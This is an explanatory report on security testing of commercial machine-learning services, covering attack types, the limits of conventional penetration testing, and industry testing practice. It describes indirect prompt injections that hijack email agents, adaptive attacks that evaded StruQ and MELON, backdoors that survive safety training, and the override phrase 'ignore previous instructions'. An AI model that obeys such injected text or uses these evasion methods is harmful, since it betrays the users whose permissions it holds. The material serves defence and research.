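# Security testing and reliability assurance for commercial machine-learning systems

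## What is a commercial machine-learning service, and what can an attacker do to it?

A commercial machine-learning service is a product that uses a trained model to answer customers' requests. It includes the software, data and permissions around the model. Banks use such services to flag suspicious payments, airports to match faces to passports, and offices to answer questions or draft documents. Some newer services are agents, which are language models with tools that let them act, for instance by sending email or running code. Security testing means attacking a service, with permission, to find out what an attacker could make it do. Assurance is the evidence that such tests, audits and certificates provide to people who did not build the service but must decide whether to rely on it.

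These products use two broad kinds of model, and one product can contain both. A predictive model returns a label or a number, such as "fraud" or a probability of 0.93. A generative model produces text, images or other content. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that predictive systems made up the majority of industrial applications as of March 2025.

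### The parts of a service

One example is an assistant that summarises a company's email and can send replies. The company, which is the customer, buys a subscription to it from a software firm, the builder. The builder rents a large model from a supplier rather than training its own.

The supplier's model is built from training data. For a large language model, this is mostly text from public websites, followed by smaller sets of example answers and human ratings that push the model towards the behaviour its developer wants. Training uses this data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The supplier keeps the parameters on its own servers, and the builder's software uses the model through a serving interface that accepts and returns text.

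When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the builder's software collects the new messages. It may also fetch related documents, such as last year's letters from the same client; engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The software puts the system prompt first, which contains the builder's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and how it should answer. An input filter, often a smaller predictive model, screens the material for phishing or forbidden requests. The model then writes its text, and an output filter screens that. If the text contains a request to use a tool, such as the function that sends a reply, the builder's software carries it out with the employee's permissions and feeds the result back to the model, which may then produce another tool request. Logs record the requests, outputs and tool calls, so they hold a second copy of much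 of the mailbox.

### Attacks on the model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and access. Most of the goals are familiar from computer security: stopping a service from working (availability), making it give wrong results (integrity), or obtaining secrets (privacy). For generative models they add misuse, where the attacker wants to use the model for something its owner has forbidden. Access is the more practical concern for a defender, because it determines who could carry out the attack.

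| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input, altered, often slightly | A wrong output for that input |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A change in what the model learns |
| Backdoor | The training data or the model itself, and later an input that carries a trigger | Chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present |
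| Model extraction | The serving interface, through queries | A copy of the model's behaviour or parameters |
| Recovery of training data | The serving interface, through queries | Records the model learned from, or facts about them |
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own request, as a user | Output that breaks the developer's rules |
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own request, as a user | A model that follows the attacker over the builder's instructions |
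| Indirect prompt injection | Material the model reads, such as an email | Control over what the model does for someone else |

Let *f* be the model and *x* an honest input. To make an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some limit *ε*, for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*) in the way the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which small change shifts the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries, so they try variants and observe the outputs. The well-known cases involve images, such as altered stop signs that vision models misclassified as speed-limit signs. In the email assistant, the natural target is the phishing filter. A fraudster rewords a message until the filter lets it through, while the human reader still gets the same false invoice.

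Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and needs less access than people might expect. Publishers of large training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new pages on them. Spam filters were one of the first cases studied, in 2008, because they learn from mail and anyone can send it.

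A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger might be a small white square in a vision model's input image, or an odd phrase in a signature line for the email assistant. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both a downstream user's fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) and additional safety training. This is a problem for the builder, who uses the supplier's model largely unchanged.

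Model extraction rarely yields an exact copy. The taxonomy cites one result that exact extraction is impossible and another that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. Still, one research team used only queries to commercial language models to derive the size of the models' internal layers and the parameters of one layer. An attacker can also use an approximate copy to develop an attack in private with white-box methods, then send only the finished attack to the real service.

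Attackers can recover training data to different degrees. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the training set, which can still be damaging if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. One common method uses the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction on a record is from the truth. Training lowers the loss on records in the set, so the attacker guesses that record *x* was among them if loss(*x*) < *τ*, where *τ* is the average loss on training records. Language models can also leak whole passages. Given the opening words of a text from its training data, a model sometimes produces the rest, including phone numbers and email addresses. A customer of the email assistant therefore has good reason to ask whether anyone trains on its mail.

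The mail can also leak even if the model was never trained on it. A user who asks the model to repeat all the text it has been given may get back the system prompt and any documents the software has just fetched. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for some models, a small fixed set of such questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both consist of ordinary text, and the same wording can serve for either. They differ in whose rules are broken and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, such as a rule against helping with fraud. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by asking it to speak as a character who never refuses. Others write the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but the model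 can still understand, such as a cipher or a less common language. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the builder's system prompt. For example, an employee might tell the assistant that its earlier instructions no longer apply and that it should now run searches the builder meant to prohibit.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, the attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. The attacker needs only the address of someone whose mail the assistant reads, not an account, a password or any dealings with the builder. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attacks much like this. In one, the attacker tells the assistant to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox. In the other, the assistant is told to send similar messages to everyone in the contact list, which turns the email into a worm.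 The attacker can hide the instructions in a part of the message that the human reader never sees. The attacker can also disable the assistant by forbidding it to search or by giving it a long, pointless task to do before each answer.

These attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form field meant for a name. The builder's system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email reach the model as a single sequence of text, and nothing in it establishes with certainty which parts are instructions.

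### Ordinary attacks on the same service

Conventional attacks still work. An attacker who steals an employee's password can read the mailbox directly or, more quickly, ask the assistant to find everything about a planned acquisition. If the builder leaves its log database open to the internet, anyone can take every customer's mail. A flaw in a software library that parses attachments may let an attacker run code on the builder's servers.

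Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, list weaknesses of this type that a tester should expect around a model: outdated machine-learning libraries, management interfaces without proper authentication, debugging endpoints that could reveal a model's internals, and serving interfaces with no limit on the number of queries. The lack of a query limit makes model extraction easier, since extraction usually takes many queries. In practice, attackers mix the two families of attack that textbooks treat separately.

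*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of small companies by Bieringer and colleagues, in which participants often drew no clear boundary between threats to the model and other security threats. The boundary matters because the two kinds of threat call for different fixes and different tests. If a thief used a stolen password to take a confidential message, the company can fix the problem by changing the password. But if the assistant forwarded the message because it followed instructions in an incoming email, there is no stolen credential to cancel, since the assistant used permissions it properly held. In testing, a scanner can recognise an outdated library by its version number, but no list exists of all the wordings that will sway a model.

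### Security, robustness, reliability and assurance

It is easy to run these four words together, and a good result on one of them may say very little about the others.

Security concerns failures that someone is trying to cause. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's guide to the NIST terms, gives the usual definition of a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Indirect prompt injection fits this definition rather badly, because the assistant is authorised to read the mail and send a reply, and the harm comes from how it uses those permissions.

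Robustness has a narrower meaning in research on attacks, where it is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Standards bodies use the word more broadly, for a system that maintains its performance under a variety of circumstances, with or without an attacker. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a speech recogniser robust because it copes with traffic noise. Customers should ask which sense the supplier means.

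Reliability means that the service works as promised in normal use. NIST adopts an international standard's definition, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. How often a service fails depends on those conditions. Suppose the email assistant misreads one ordinary message in 10,000. That would be excellent for most offices, but the rate is an average over the mail that people normally send, and an attacker does not pick messages at random from that mail. Reliability depends on the probability that *f*(*x*) is wrong when *x* comes from everyday use, whereas robustness depends on whether an attacker can find any *x*, among all the messages they are able to send, for which *f*(*x*) is wrong. An attacker who finds one such message can send it to every customer the builder has.

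Assurance is evidence about the service rather than a property of it. The evidence must support a particular claim, and someone outside the development team must be able to justifiably rely on it. A year without an outage supports a claim about reliability but not about robustness. A builder may also have a robust assistant but lack assurance because they have no way to show a customer that it is robust. Standards also use the related term validation, which NIST, following ISO 9000, defines as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A validated model may still be easy to fool, because an attacker's use is not an intended one.

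### Who answers for which part

The supplier, the builder and the customer each control some parts of the email assistant and can do little about the rest. Under a long-standing convention in cloud computing for such cases, the more of a system a customer rents ready-made, the less of it the customer has to secure. But even with finished software, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer remains responsible for its data, for who may use the service and for its own account settings.

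The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) extends the convention to AI products in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). One example is a prompt injection that gets past a customer-facing chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data. The model's supplier is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The chatbot's builder is accountable for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, for deciding what the chatbot could reach and for its own incident procedures. The operator of the underlying cloud platform has to keep customers' processes separate from one another.

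The builder is the most exposed party, with duties to both its supplier and its customers. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* compares it to a firm that rents out cars it did not make. The builder must follow the supplier's terms of service and acceptable-use policy, set terms for its own customers, and take responsibility for what it has added.

CoSAI assigns responsibility for individual pieces of text. In finished software, the customer is responsible for the user's input, the builder for the system prompt and the retrieved documents, and the supplier for the built-in safety prompts. When the customer develops its own assistant on a rented platform, it becomes responsible for the system prompt, and responsibility for the retrieved documents is shared. A hostile email is the builder's responsibility if the assistant fetches it, because it looks like a retrieved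 document, but the customer's if an employee pastes it into the chat window, even though the attack and the damage may be identical. Shared responsibility also seems to conflict with CoSAI's principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

Accountability also depends on how much freedom the assistant has to act, which CoSAI grades from level 0 to level 5. If the assistant drafts replies and an employee approves each one (level 2), the builder is accountable for the assistant's behaviour and has to make the approval step work. If the assistant sends routine replies itself and people step in only for exceptions (level 4), the builder shares accountability with the provider of the underlying agent software, and the customer still has to define what the assistant may do without approval. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies for failures to regulation and to the contracts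 between the parties.

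## Why does ordinary security testing miss weaknesses in the model?

Companies usually test software security with vulnerability scans and penetration tests. A vulnerability scan compares the installed software with lists of known flaws. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to find exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems. Both work best when a flaw is in a particular place in the code, appears every time someone repeats the steps that trigger it, and goes away when a programmer changes that code. Flaws in the software around a model usually meet these conditions, but a flaw in the model itself can meet none of them.

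### Two flaws, from discovery to fix

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to language models and manages credentials for them. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw reported through their bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding problems. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the flaw to one database query. To check a caller's key, the gateway pasted the key into the text of the query. A caller with no account could therefore send a "key" that contained database commands, and the database would run them.

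The rest was routine. The developers could reproduce the problem because a malicious key has the same effect on every vulnerable copy with the same settings. They changed the query so that it always passes the key to the database separately from the command. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaffer write that the team validated the fix and released a stable version before disclosing the flaw. The flaw is present in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and fixed in later ones, so a scanner can now find it by checking the version number.

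ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model drafted a prompt injection, tried it on a simulation of the agent, received a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the draft. One resulting attack was an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

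Testing found this weakness too, although it took a specially trained attacker. Finding faulty code to fix is harder, because the agent was supposed to read the inbox and had permission to send mail. It obeyed the email because of the model's parameters, and nobody can tell which of them to correct. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, contrast this opacity with common software flaws, which tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a misconfigured access control.

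The failure is also harder to reproduce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software often picks partly at random among the likely ones. The same email can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next. A phishing filter that returns a score is usually more consistent, so this problem mainly affects generative models.

OpenAI has different rules for rewarding outside researchers who find software flaws and those who find weaknesses in its models. Its 2023 security bounty credited people for a unique vulnerability that led to "a code or configuration change" (Fortune, 2023). A separate safety bounty, announced in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works one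 time in ten. A criminal who sends that attack to 1,000 mailboxes can expect about 100 successes.

OpenAI's fix for Atlas was to train a new version of the model against the newly found attacks and strengthen the safeguards around it. Training changes many parameters together, including some that affect unrelated requests. The new model may therefore fail on messages that the old one handled correctly, so testers have to start again rather than check one repaired part.

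Retesting a model also proves less than retesting ordinary software. If LiteLLM's developers resend the malicious key and it fails, they know why it failed and that other keys will fail for the same reason. If the resignation email fails against the new model, OpenAI learns something about that email but little about a reworded one. Even that result needs repeated runs, because an attack that still succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and expects that nobody will ever fully solve it.

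### How many harmless changes add up to an error

A model can have a serious weakness even when none of its parts is faulty. Suppose, for example, that a fraud filter describes each message by 1,000 numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means "fraud", and one fraudulent message scores 0.5.

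The attacker wants to lower the score by changing every feature slightly, by at most *ε*. The best strategy is to lower each feature that has a positive weight and raise each feature that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights:

*ε* × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10*ε*

Setting 10*ε* equal to 0.5 gives *ε* = 0.05. If the features run from 0 to 1, a change of one-twentieth of the range in each feature brings the message to the decision boundary, and anything more gets it through. (Real attackers often cannot set every feature freely, since a fraudulent invoice still has to ask for money.)

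The weakness doesn't come from any single weight. If a programmer set one weight to zero and the score stayed at 0.5, the attacker would only have to raise *ε* from 0.05 to 0.05005. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula: with *n* features and an average weight of size *m*, the score can move by *εmn*. This total grows with the number of features, even though the change to each feature stays the same size.

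Now suppose a tester checks the same filter with random changes, raising or lowering each feature by 0.05 with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.016. The score would reach the boundary only if all 1,000 changes went in the right direction, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the changes were about 32 times larger, roughly one random try in six would get the message through. Testing with random input, called fuzzing, is a standard security method that finds many crashes in ordinary software, but a tester who relied on it here would conclude that the filter was very stable.

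*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) similarly found that a linear classifier with 2,500 features was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to adversarial noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this filter. Later experiments count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are strongly non-linear even very close to an input, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model but simplifies how a neural network behaves.

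The gap between directed and random changes appears in real networks, whatever its cause. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell two kinds of object apart in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A typical network classified 95.8% of the test images correctly, yet a directed attack could fool it on about 90% of them. The researchers then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the smallest directed change they had found. Only 0.17% of those images produced an error on any of the 2,000 tries. With random changes up to ten times the size of the directed one, more than half of the images were still classified correctly every time. Sutton and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that the chance of hitting an error at random shrinks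 exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so running more random tests is not a practical way to find these errors.

Training a model on examples built to fool it reduces errors more than training it on random noise, but does not eliminate them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit recogniser that misclassified 89.4% of such examples. After training on them, a larger version of the model misclassified 17.9% of new ones, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

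### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

Text has no obvious equivalent of *ε*, and language models have a further weakness of their own, prompt injection. Security professionals often explain it by comparing it with SQL injection, as the NIST taxonomy does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

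The LiteLLM flaw was an SQL injection, and its repair shows how such flaws are fixed. The vulnerable version sent the database a single string containing both the command and the key, with only punctuation to mark where the key ended. An attacker could write a key that included this punctuation and then added a command. The repaired version uses a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder for the key and sends the key separately. The database then treats whatever the key contains as a value to look up, never as part of the command, so the repair also protects against malicious keys that nobody has thought of yet.

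A language model has no such blank, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Builders can mark an incoming email as data, and developers can train the model to give priority to the builder's instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but the marks are still part of the model's input. How reliably the model follows them depends on its training, and no other component enforces the boundary. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does not enforce it either, because an attacker can word the same idea in too many other ways to block.

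David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its higher privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Builders should therefore limit what a successful prompt injection can achieve, and if they cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever find a complete fix. Even if someone finds one, SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because so many websites had come to depend on databases without adopting the protection.

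### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into language models. One defence, StruQ ("structured queries"), trains a model on examples of injection so that it learns to ignore commands in the data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past it with text that imitated a system prompt. According to this text, the software handling the output required a "validation token" in the first line, and the token was the word the attacker wanted the model to print.

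This was an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Computer security specialists have long assumed that attackers will do this. Yet Nasr and colleagues found that people who propose defences for language models mostly test them on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. When the researchers attacked 12 such defences adaptively, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

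An adaptive attack is a loop. The attacker tries several wordings, sees which come closest to working, and writes new ones based on those. A program can run the loop, often with another language model suggesting the changes, or a person can do it by trial and error. What they learn depends on the defence:

- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. The successful attack presented the malicious action as a step that the model had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the request did not help, because the attack relied on the model wanting to fulfil it.
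- MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON concludes that the material contains an injection. An attacker who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise.
- Detectors screen text for signs of an attack. One successful injection looked like an ordinary office policy: rescheduling a meeting required deleting a temporary file. A detector strict enough to block that note would also block many genuine ones.

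A fixed test would have missed all three attacks because they were devised only after someone had studied the defence. Training a model on a fixed list of attacks has a similar problem. A translation program is still useful if it fails on some unfamiliar sentences, but an attacker can choose whichever unfamiliar attacks a defence fails to stop.

In earlier research on image models, simple variations on known attacks repeatedly broke defences from leading conferences. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it recalculates the attacks against the current model during training, and the benefit covers only the kinds of attack used. Similarly, OpenAI keeps training its Atlas agent against the company's best automated attacker. But surviving an automated attacker is not enough, because in an online competition that Nasr and colleagues ran,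 human participants collectively beat every defence they faced, including in cases where the automated search had failed.

Weak defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether an attacker could beat each defence at all, not what resources that would take. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their wording, so a builder who monitors failed tool calls may notice them before they succeed. Monitoring helps less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system.

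### A robust model behind a leaking database

Replacing ordinary tests with tests of the model would be a mistake too. The LiteLLM flaw let someone without an account read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, by sending a malicious key in a request header. The attack did not depend on any model's response, so an attacker could have taken the gateway's stored credentials even if every model behind it had been perfectly robust. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10, although Dholakia and Jaffer note that the practical damage depends on how each customer sets up the gateway and what its database contains.

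A team that only sends prompts and grades the answers would probably miss this flaw. A conventional penetration tester who examined how the gateway checks keys might well find it, and a scanner can now find it in seconds.

### One discipline or two?

In computer security, a red team imitates a real adversary to learn what one could achieve. An AI red team does this for AI products, testing both the model and the software around it. Specialists disagree about whether AI red teaming is a branch of security red teaming or a separate discipline.

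Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it goes through the model. A test that covers only the model, or only the rest of the system, does not imitate them. Yet the two groups of specialists work largely separately. In a review of published work that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none reported scanning for conventional flaws or exploiting them. Some vulnerabilities appear only when parts interact, so two separate tests could each find nothing wrong with a product that an attacker can break into.

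Their other reason is that the older field has procedures the newer one lacks, such as written rules of engagement and an established process for disclosing flaws to everyone affected. As an example of what can happen without good coordination, they cite researchers who told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one.

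The best argument for a separate discipline is that conventional security work aims to produce a patch, and many model failures can't be patched. With prompt injection, testers have no faulty line of code to report, and customers can't check a version number to confirm that the problem is gone. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has lived with unpatchable flaws before. They point to Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too widely used to replace. In both cases, defenders block known attacks and add safeguards that make new ones harder. The comparison is fair, but unpatchable flaws are normal in language models and exceptional in conventional security.

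Advocates of separation also cite differences in skills and scope. In *AI Red Teaming*, Peterson (2025) writes that the work draws on linguistics and psychology and that many successful practitioners have been artists or writers. Peterson considers giving the job to existing security teams inadequate and potentially dangerous. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells AI security products, and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Still, some of the work does lie outside traditional security. For example, a chatbot can give a distressed user harmful advice even when there is no attacker.

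The two camps agree on more than they seem to. Peterson proposes that AI red teams include security professionals and test the supporting infrastructure. Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to consult psychologists when an engagement covers psychological harm. The evidence from Nasr and colleagues favours the older field on how to attack a model. They conclude that testing a language model's defences is more like computer security, where experts craft attacks for a particular target, than like research on image models, where testers mostly relied on standard programs.

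OpenAI has separate rules for its safety and security bounties, but the teams behind them can pass reports to each other. A flaw in the email assistant could easily need both teams, since an injected instruction does little harm unless the assistant's permissions are too broad.

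## Who inside a company tests the model?

OpenAI has both a security team and a safety team, so it can pass a report between them. At a more typical company that builds machine-learning services, the security department tests software, and data scientists measure the model's accuracy. Either group could test the model by attacking it, but interview studies from 2020 to 2023 found that usually nobody did. By 2026 many more companies were checking their AI products in some way, though not necessarily by attacking them. Where companies do employ people to attack their models, managers do not always want the attacks to succeed.

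### What researchers found from 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for the earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only three of the 25 that gave a usable answer secured their machine-learning systems. The other 22 lacked the right tools.

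The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 25 of 28 without the right tools, and the March 2021 revision still contains both figures. They would agree if the introduction counted the three government bodies that gave no usable answer as lacking tools. 22 of 25 is the safer figure because it matches the breakdown of answers.

The sample probably made industry look better prepared than it was. It included no startups. Of its 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and ten were cybersecurity firms. Yet only six organisations, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

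That ranking was defensible at the time, judging by what practitioners had seen. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 32 questions of 139 practitioners, recruited through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities. Twenty-four respondents had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work, but only five of their descriptions fitted an attack on a model. Three described evasion, another name for the use of adversarial examples, and in two of those cases the respondents doubted that anyone had acted deliberately. The other two described poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation threatened their jobs. The remaining 19 descriptions covered data breaches or ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power, or were too vague to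 classify.

Organisations had more protective measures in place if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had more mature AI projects. Their size made no significant difference. Past incidents may have led companies to add measures, but companies with better controls also notice more incidents, so the cause could run the other way.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Only one had proactively tested a model for weaknesses an attacker could use. None monitored their models for attacks, and a company that never looks for attacks will report very few. Nearly half did not know that this kind of attack existed.

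Mink and colleagues recruited their participants on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, without mentioning security, so that they would not attract only people who already cared about it. Freelancers may not be typical of the profession, and 21 people are too few to support a percentage. Even in a random sample, one person in 21 would be compatible with a true share of almost a quarter at the 95% confidence level. The interviews are more useful as evidence of why the testing did not happen.

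### Why nobody had the job

In most cases nobody had assigned the testing. Participants gave different answers about who should protect the model. One named the security programmer, another the web developers, a third the IT staff and a fourth the company's owner. The people they named may well have thought it was the data scientists' job. A data scientist and manager in banking had never worked on a project with the information security team and said that "we live in two different sets of worlds".

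Different teams often collected the data and built the model. Some data scientists did not know whether anyone had checked the data they received, and one data engineer did not know what the modellers would do with the data. This separation is a particular problem with data poisoning, because attackers tamper with the data during collection but the wrong output appears only when customers use the product.

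Participants who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood them. One engineer's company let outsiders query its models through an exposed interface, so any of them could try an adversarial example. The engineer believed that an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's back-end systems. The bank's clients could send inputs to its models and read the outputs, which is enough access for some attacks that recover training data, yet the banking manager expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models.

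Required company courses covered passwords and phishing, and some participants took further security courses because clients demanded the certificates. No participant reported a course of either kind that covered attacks on models.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals about their training and concerns. Those with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern. The lack of a significant link proves little in a sample of 12, and the link with machine-learning work experience only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The paper appeared in 2026, but the researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the survey is weak evidence about present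 practice. It also did not establish who, if anyone, attacked the models at the participants' companies.

Time, money and accuracy were also obstacles to defending models. One engineer said that projects were so short that nobody had the time or energy to develop defences. A data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency thought that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and an analyst expected a bank to reject them because it would lose money.

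The objection about accuracy applies only to defences, because testing whether a fraud filter is easy to fool does not make the filter any worse. But the test may reveal a weakness that the company can fix only by giving up some accuracy, which gives a manager under pressure a reason not to run it.

### What companies check in 2026

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, so lack of concern is no longer the main obstacle to testing. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once.

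An organisation could be among the 64% without anyone having attacked a model, because the question is about having a process, whatever it involves and whoever carries it out. The organisation might send the supplier a questionnaire, check where its data will go, ask for a certificate, or commission a penetration test of the surrounding software. These are all sensible steps, and each counts as assessing the security of an AI tool.

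The 64% is also not comparable with the three organisations in 25 that Kumar and colleagues found. Kumar and colleagues, like Mink and colleagues, interviewed people involved in building models, while the World Economic Forum asked about tools that organisations deploy, many of which they presumably bought. The rise from 37% to 64% probably means that buyers have become more careful, but it is weak evidence that sellers test their models more than they used to.

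More than a third of the organisations that assess their tools do so only once. A single assessment is weak for any software, but weaker for a model because the supplier may replace it. The supplier of an email assistant, for example, may change the model several times a year, and each new version needs testing again. A periodic review helps if it happens to follow a replacement.

### Which team finds what

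A company can leave the testing to its security team or its machine-learning team, set up a central AI red team, or rely on the model's supplier. None of the researchers cited here gave different teams the same product to attack, so any comparison must rely on what practitioners said about their work and what each team can see.

The easiest choice is to leave model testing to the security team, because it already exists. On the email assistant, that team should find the exposed log database, the outdated attachment library and any management page that lacks a password. Some participants Mink and colleagues interviewed worked with security teams that inspected their systems and ran penetration tests on the infrastructure, but the models themselves mostly went untested.

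Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against adversarial manipulation. The analysts were used to ordinary software, where they could assume that a library from Google or Facebook had been through heavy security testing. Once a model was in use, machine-learning systems also provided few of the records analysts rely on to investigate other incidents.

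Security teams can learn to test models. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues had seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, so these tests can cover the model if the agreed scope includes it and the testers know how to test it.

The machine-learning team has better access to the model. Unless it rents the model, the team has the parameters and can run white-box attacks. It also knows where the training data is thin. But the teams described to Mink and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on ordinary data. Some tried to break their models by hand, and one data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they succeeded. Others tried unusual formats, negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences.

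Tests like these catch failures that customers would otherwise run into by accident. They are much less likely to catch a fraudulent invoice reworded to get past a filter, because the successful version may look like ordinary mail. Monitoring has the same weakness. One engineer's team compared current data with data from a month earlier, which might reveal large-scale poisoning but would probably miss a single well-chosen message. A machine-learning team working alone is also unlikely to examine the assistant's mailbox permissions, and it has to report the flaws in its own work.

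A central AI red team should cover both the model and the software around it. It has the best chance of discovering that a stranger's email can make an AI assistant send confidential mail, because that takes some understanding of both permissions and how models follow instructions. It can also reuse an attack that worked on one product to test others. Kumar and colleagues mention only one such team, at Facebook. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI now also have AI red teams.

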